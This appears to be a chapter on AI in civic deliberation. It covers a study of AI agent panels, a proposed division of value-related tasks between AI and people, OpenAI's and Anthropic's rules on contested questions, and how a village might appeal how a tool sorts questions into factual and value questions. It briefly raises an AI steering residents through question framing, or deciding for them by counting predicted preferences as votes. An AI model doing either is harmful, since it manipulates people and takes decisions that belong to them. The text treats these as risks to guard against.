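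### Why models are poor substitutes for citizens

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tested whether AI systems can take part in discussions about what a group should do, which forecasting contests don't show. It used groups of five AI agents and topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, health care and the future of a bridge. The agents ran on late-2025 models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked the policy options before and after a two-round discussion. Some groups received only a basic instruction to deliberate, some received detailed advice on how to do it well, and some did the rating and ranking twice without any discussion. The study covered 1,980 runs.

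Flechtner judged the outcome with the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether a group's disagreements about policy match its disagreements about the reasons:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |c - p|$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs of participants, *c* is the correlation between a pair's ratings of the considerations, and *p* is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Suppose two residents largely agree about the considerations (*c* = 0.8) but not about what to do (*p* = 0.2). Their index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If they disagreed equally about both, their index would be 1, the maximum. So a high index reflects an understanding of why people disagree and doesn't require consensus.

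| | People | AI agents with detailed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 (includes agents with the basic instruction) |
| Gain in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Variety of views at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in variety | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The agents were as respectful as the people in a European deliberative poll and gave reasons about as well, but discussion improved their index less than a third as much as it did for people in the citizens' assemblies. They gained most on the bridge, a practical local question, and got worse on ethically contested topics such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Their initial views were also about a third as varied as people's.

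Giving the agents different personalities didn't fix this. In a smaller trial of 60 discussions, Flechtner built profiles from real participants' survey answers, which raised the starting variety to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index still didn't improve. People in the assemblies had moved closer together mainly in their policy preferences, while the agents moved closer only in how they rated the considerations. Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents were adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions.

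He concludes that language models should serve deliberation as tools, not participants. The difference depends on whether people treat the output as material for their own reasoning or as a position someone has already reasoned out. On this view, it is acceptable to use models to translate, gather information, prompt people to reflect and flag abuse.

The study is good evidence against replacing a citizens' panel with a panel of models. It is weaker evidence against letting one model join a human discussion, because every participant was an AI agent. Most groups also consisted of five copies of the same model with the same instructions and no randomness in their wording, so their similarity isn't surprising. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with more variety (about 9.5), but still only half as much as people. Newer models may do better. The index's list of considerations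 mixes factual beliefs with values, so we can't tell from it which of the two the agents handled badly.

These results are consistent with the forecasting contests, because a model can be excellent at predicting how often a river will flood and still poorly represent the people who live beside it.

### Four jobs for AI on values

*Eliciting values* is the safest of the four jobs. An AI system can privately ask each resident, in their own language, what matters to them about the river, and follow up on vague answers. The main danger is the wording of the questions. Ivanković discusses the political theorist Jamie Kelly's argument that democracies must take into account framing effects, in which people decide differently when the same problem is described in different but equivalent words. An AI system could use framing to steer residents, but it could also test for framing effects by telling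 half of them that the barrier will hold in 49 years out of 50 and the other half that it will fail in one year out of 50. If the two groups answer differently, the council should be cautious about both sets of answers.

*Checking for consistency* is useful if the person decides what to change. Someone might say that dry homes matter three times as much as the view and then reject every plan that affects the view. The stated weights may be wrong, or the plans may threaten something that wasn't on the list. Sometimes the mistake is factual, as in a case Ivanković cites from the philosopher Emma Bullock, where a Muslim patient refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes his religion counts it as breaking his fast. A tool that told him what the doctrine says would help him act on his own values, without trying to replace them by telling him to care less about fasting.

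*Predicting values* saves time, but the predictions need checking. Flechtner describes a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 language models with 526 people who had taken part in deliberations on 24 cases. The models' answers fitted the human pattern of reasoning less well than people's own answers (0.18 against 0.34 on the index), and people did better in 19 of the 24 cases. A prediction can serve as a draft that a resident corrects, but if it counts as a vote before the resident has seen it, the system is deciding for them.

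*Deciding values* should stay with people. A forecaster can earn trust by being right, but no later event will show that a group gave the river view the right weight. The people who have to live with the decision are also the ones with a claim to make it. The best counterargument is that people can't attend to thousands of small choices. Buterin's method makes sense for those if anyone can demand a human review, but it makes much less sense for a few large choices that people have time to discuss.

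DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* argues that assemblies also train people in skills such as reasoning, listening and working through conflict. Participants lose almost none of this practice when translation or scheduling is automated. They lose some when AI writes a first summary, though that may be worth it. If AI makes sense of the discussion for them, they are no longer deliberating. DemocracyNext leaves open what to do when a tool produces a better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written themselves. For a factual estimate, the group should usually accept the help, as people do with a calculator. For a ranking of values, "better" has no clear meaning until the participants have said what they want.

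### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that make language models already have rules about facts and values, and a council that uses one of these models inherits them.

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it told models to take an objective point of view by default. On factual matters, they were to rely on evidence and reliable sources. On moral questions and others where people reasonably differ, they were to describe the significant views fairly without pushing one of their own. On polarising questions with mixed evidence, they were to explain the balance of evidence without giving fringe views too much weight.

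Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. It says that, by default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the facts plainly, even if some people dislike the answer.

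Both companies therefore treat factual and value questions differently, and both reject false balance about facts. But a model has to classify a question before it can follow either company's rules. If a resident asks, "Is the riverbank safe?", a model that classes the question as factual might report a 2% chance of a flood each year and answer "yes", which hides a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. A model that classes it as contested might describe two sides of a debate and leave out the 2%. A good answer would give the number and explain that residents disagree about whether it is low enough.

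The companies wrote these rules mainly for conversations with individuals, not for group decisions. They also let businesses that build on their models change some of the defaults, so a council should ask its supplier which instructions the tool follows when it sorts questions.

### Who decides which kind a question is?

Whoever sorts the questions into factual and value questions gains power over the outcome, as the farmers in Minnesota had reason to fear. A tool for groups therefore needs a way for people to appeal how a question was sorted.

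Suppose the village's tool puts "The barrier would do no serious harm to the river" on the factual list and sends it to two ecologists. An angler objects that "serious" is a value judgment. The village could handle her objection in three ways.

The group could hold *a vote of the participants* on whether a question is factual. A vote is quick and easy to understand, but Pew's survey suggests that people may call a finding an opinion because they disagree with it, so a majority might vote to take it off the factual list. Requiring support from both camps would stop one side from doing this alone. It would also leave the question unclassified whenever the camps disagreed about how to sort it, which is likely when the answer matters.

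*A mixed panel* could hear the objection instead, perhaps with two ecologists, two randomly chosen residents and a chair whom both camps accept. It would have to give reasons, which later panels could follow in similar cases. A panel would probably sort questions more carefully than voters would, but it takes time, can't hear hundreds of objections, and gives influence to whoever appoints its members.

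The last option is to give every participant *a right to move a question* from one list to the other. This protects people whom a majority or a panel would ignore. But in its simple form it is easy to abuse, because an opponent of the barrier could move every inconvenient finding to the value list, and a supporter could move them all back.

A right to *add* a question would work better than a right to move one. The angler would keep the ecologists' question on the factual list but reword it without the disputed term, as "How many fish would the barrier kill each year?" She would then add "How many would be too many?" to the value list. This would prevent people from using the right to remove evidence or using the factual list to keep a value judgment from voters. The lists would grow, so the village might limit each resident to three additions or require ten signatures.

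The village could then save the panel for objections that might change the result. An AI system can help by calculating the decision both ways. If the barrier is still the better choice whether residents would accept the loss of ten fish or none, the angler's question can be recorded without a hearing. If the answer would reverse the decision, the panel should hear her. The AI system can suggest how to split the questions, but it shouldn't rule on appeals against its own sorting. A random sample of residents could approve the appeal rules before anyone knows which side the rules will help.
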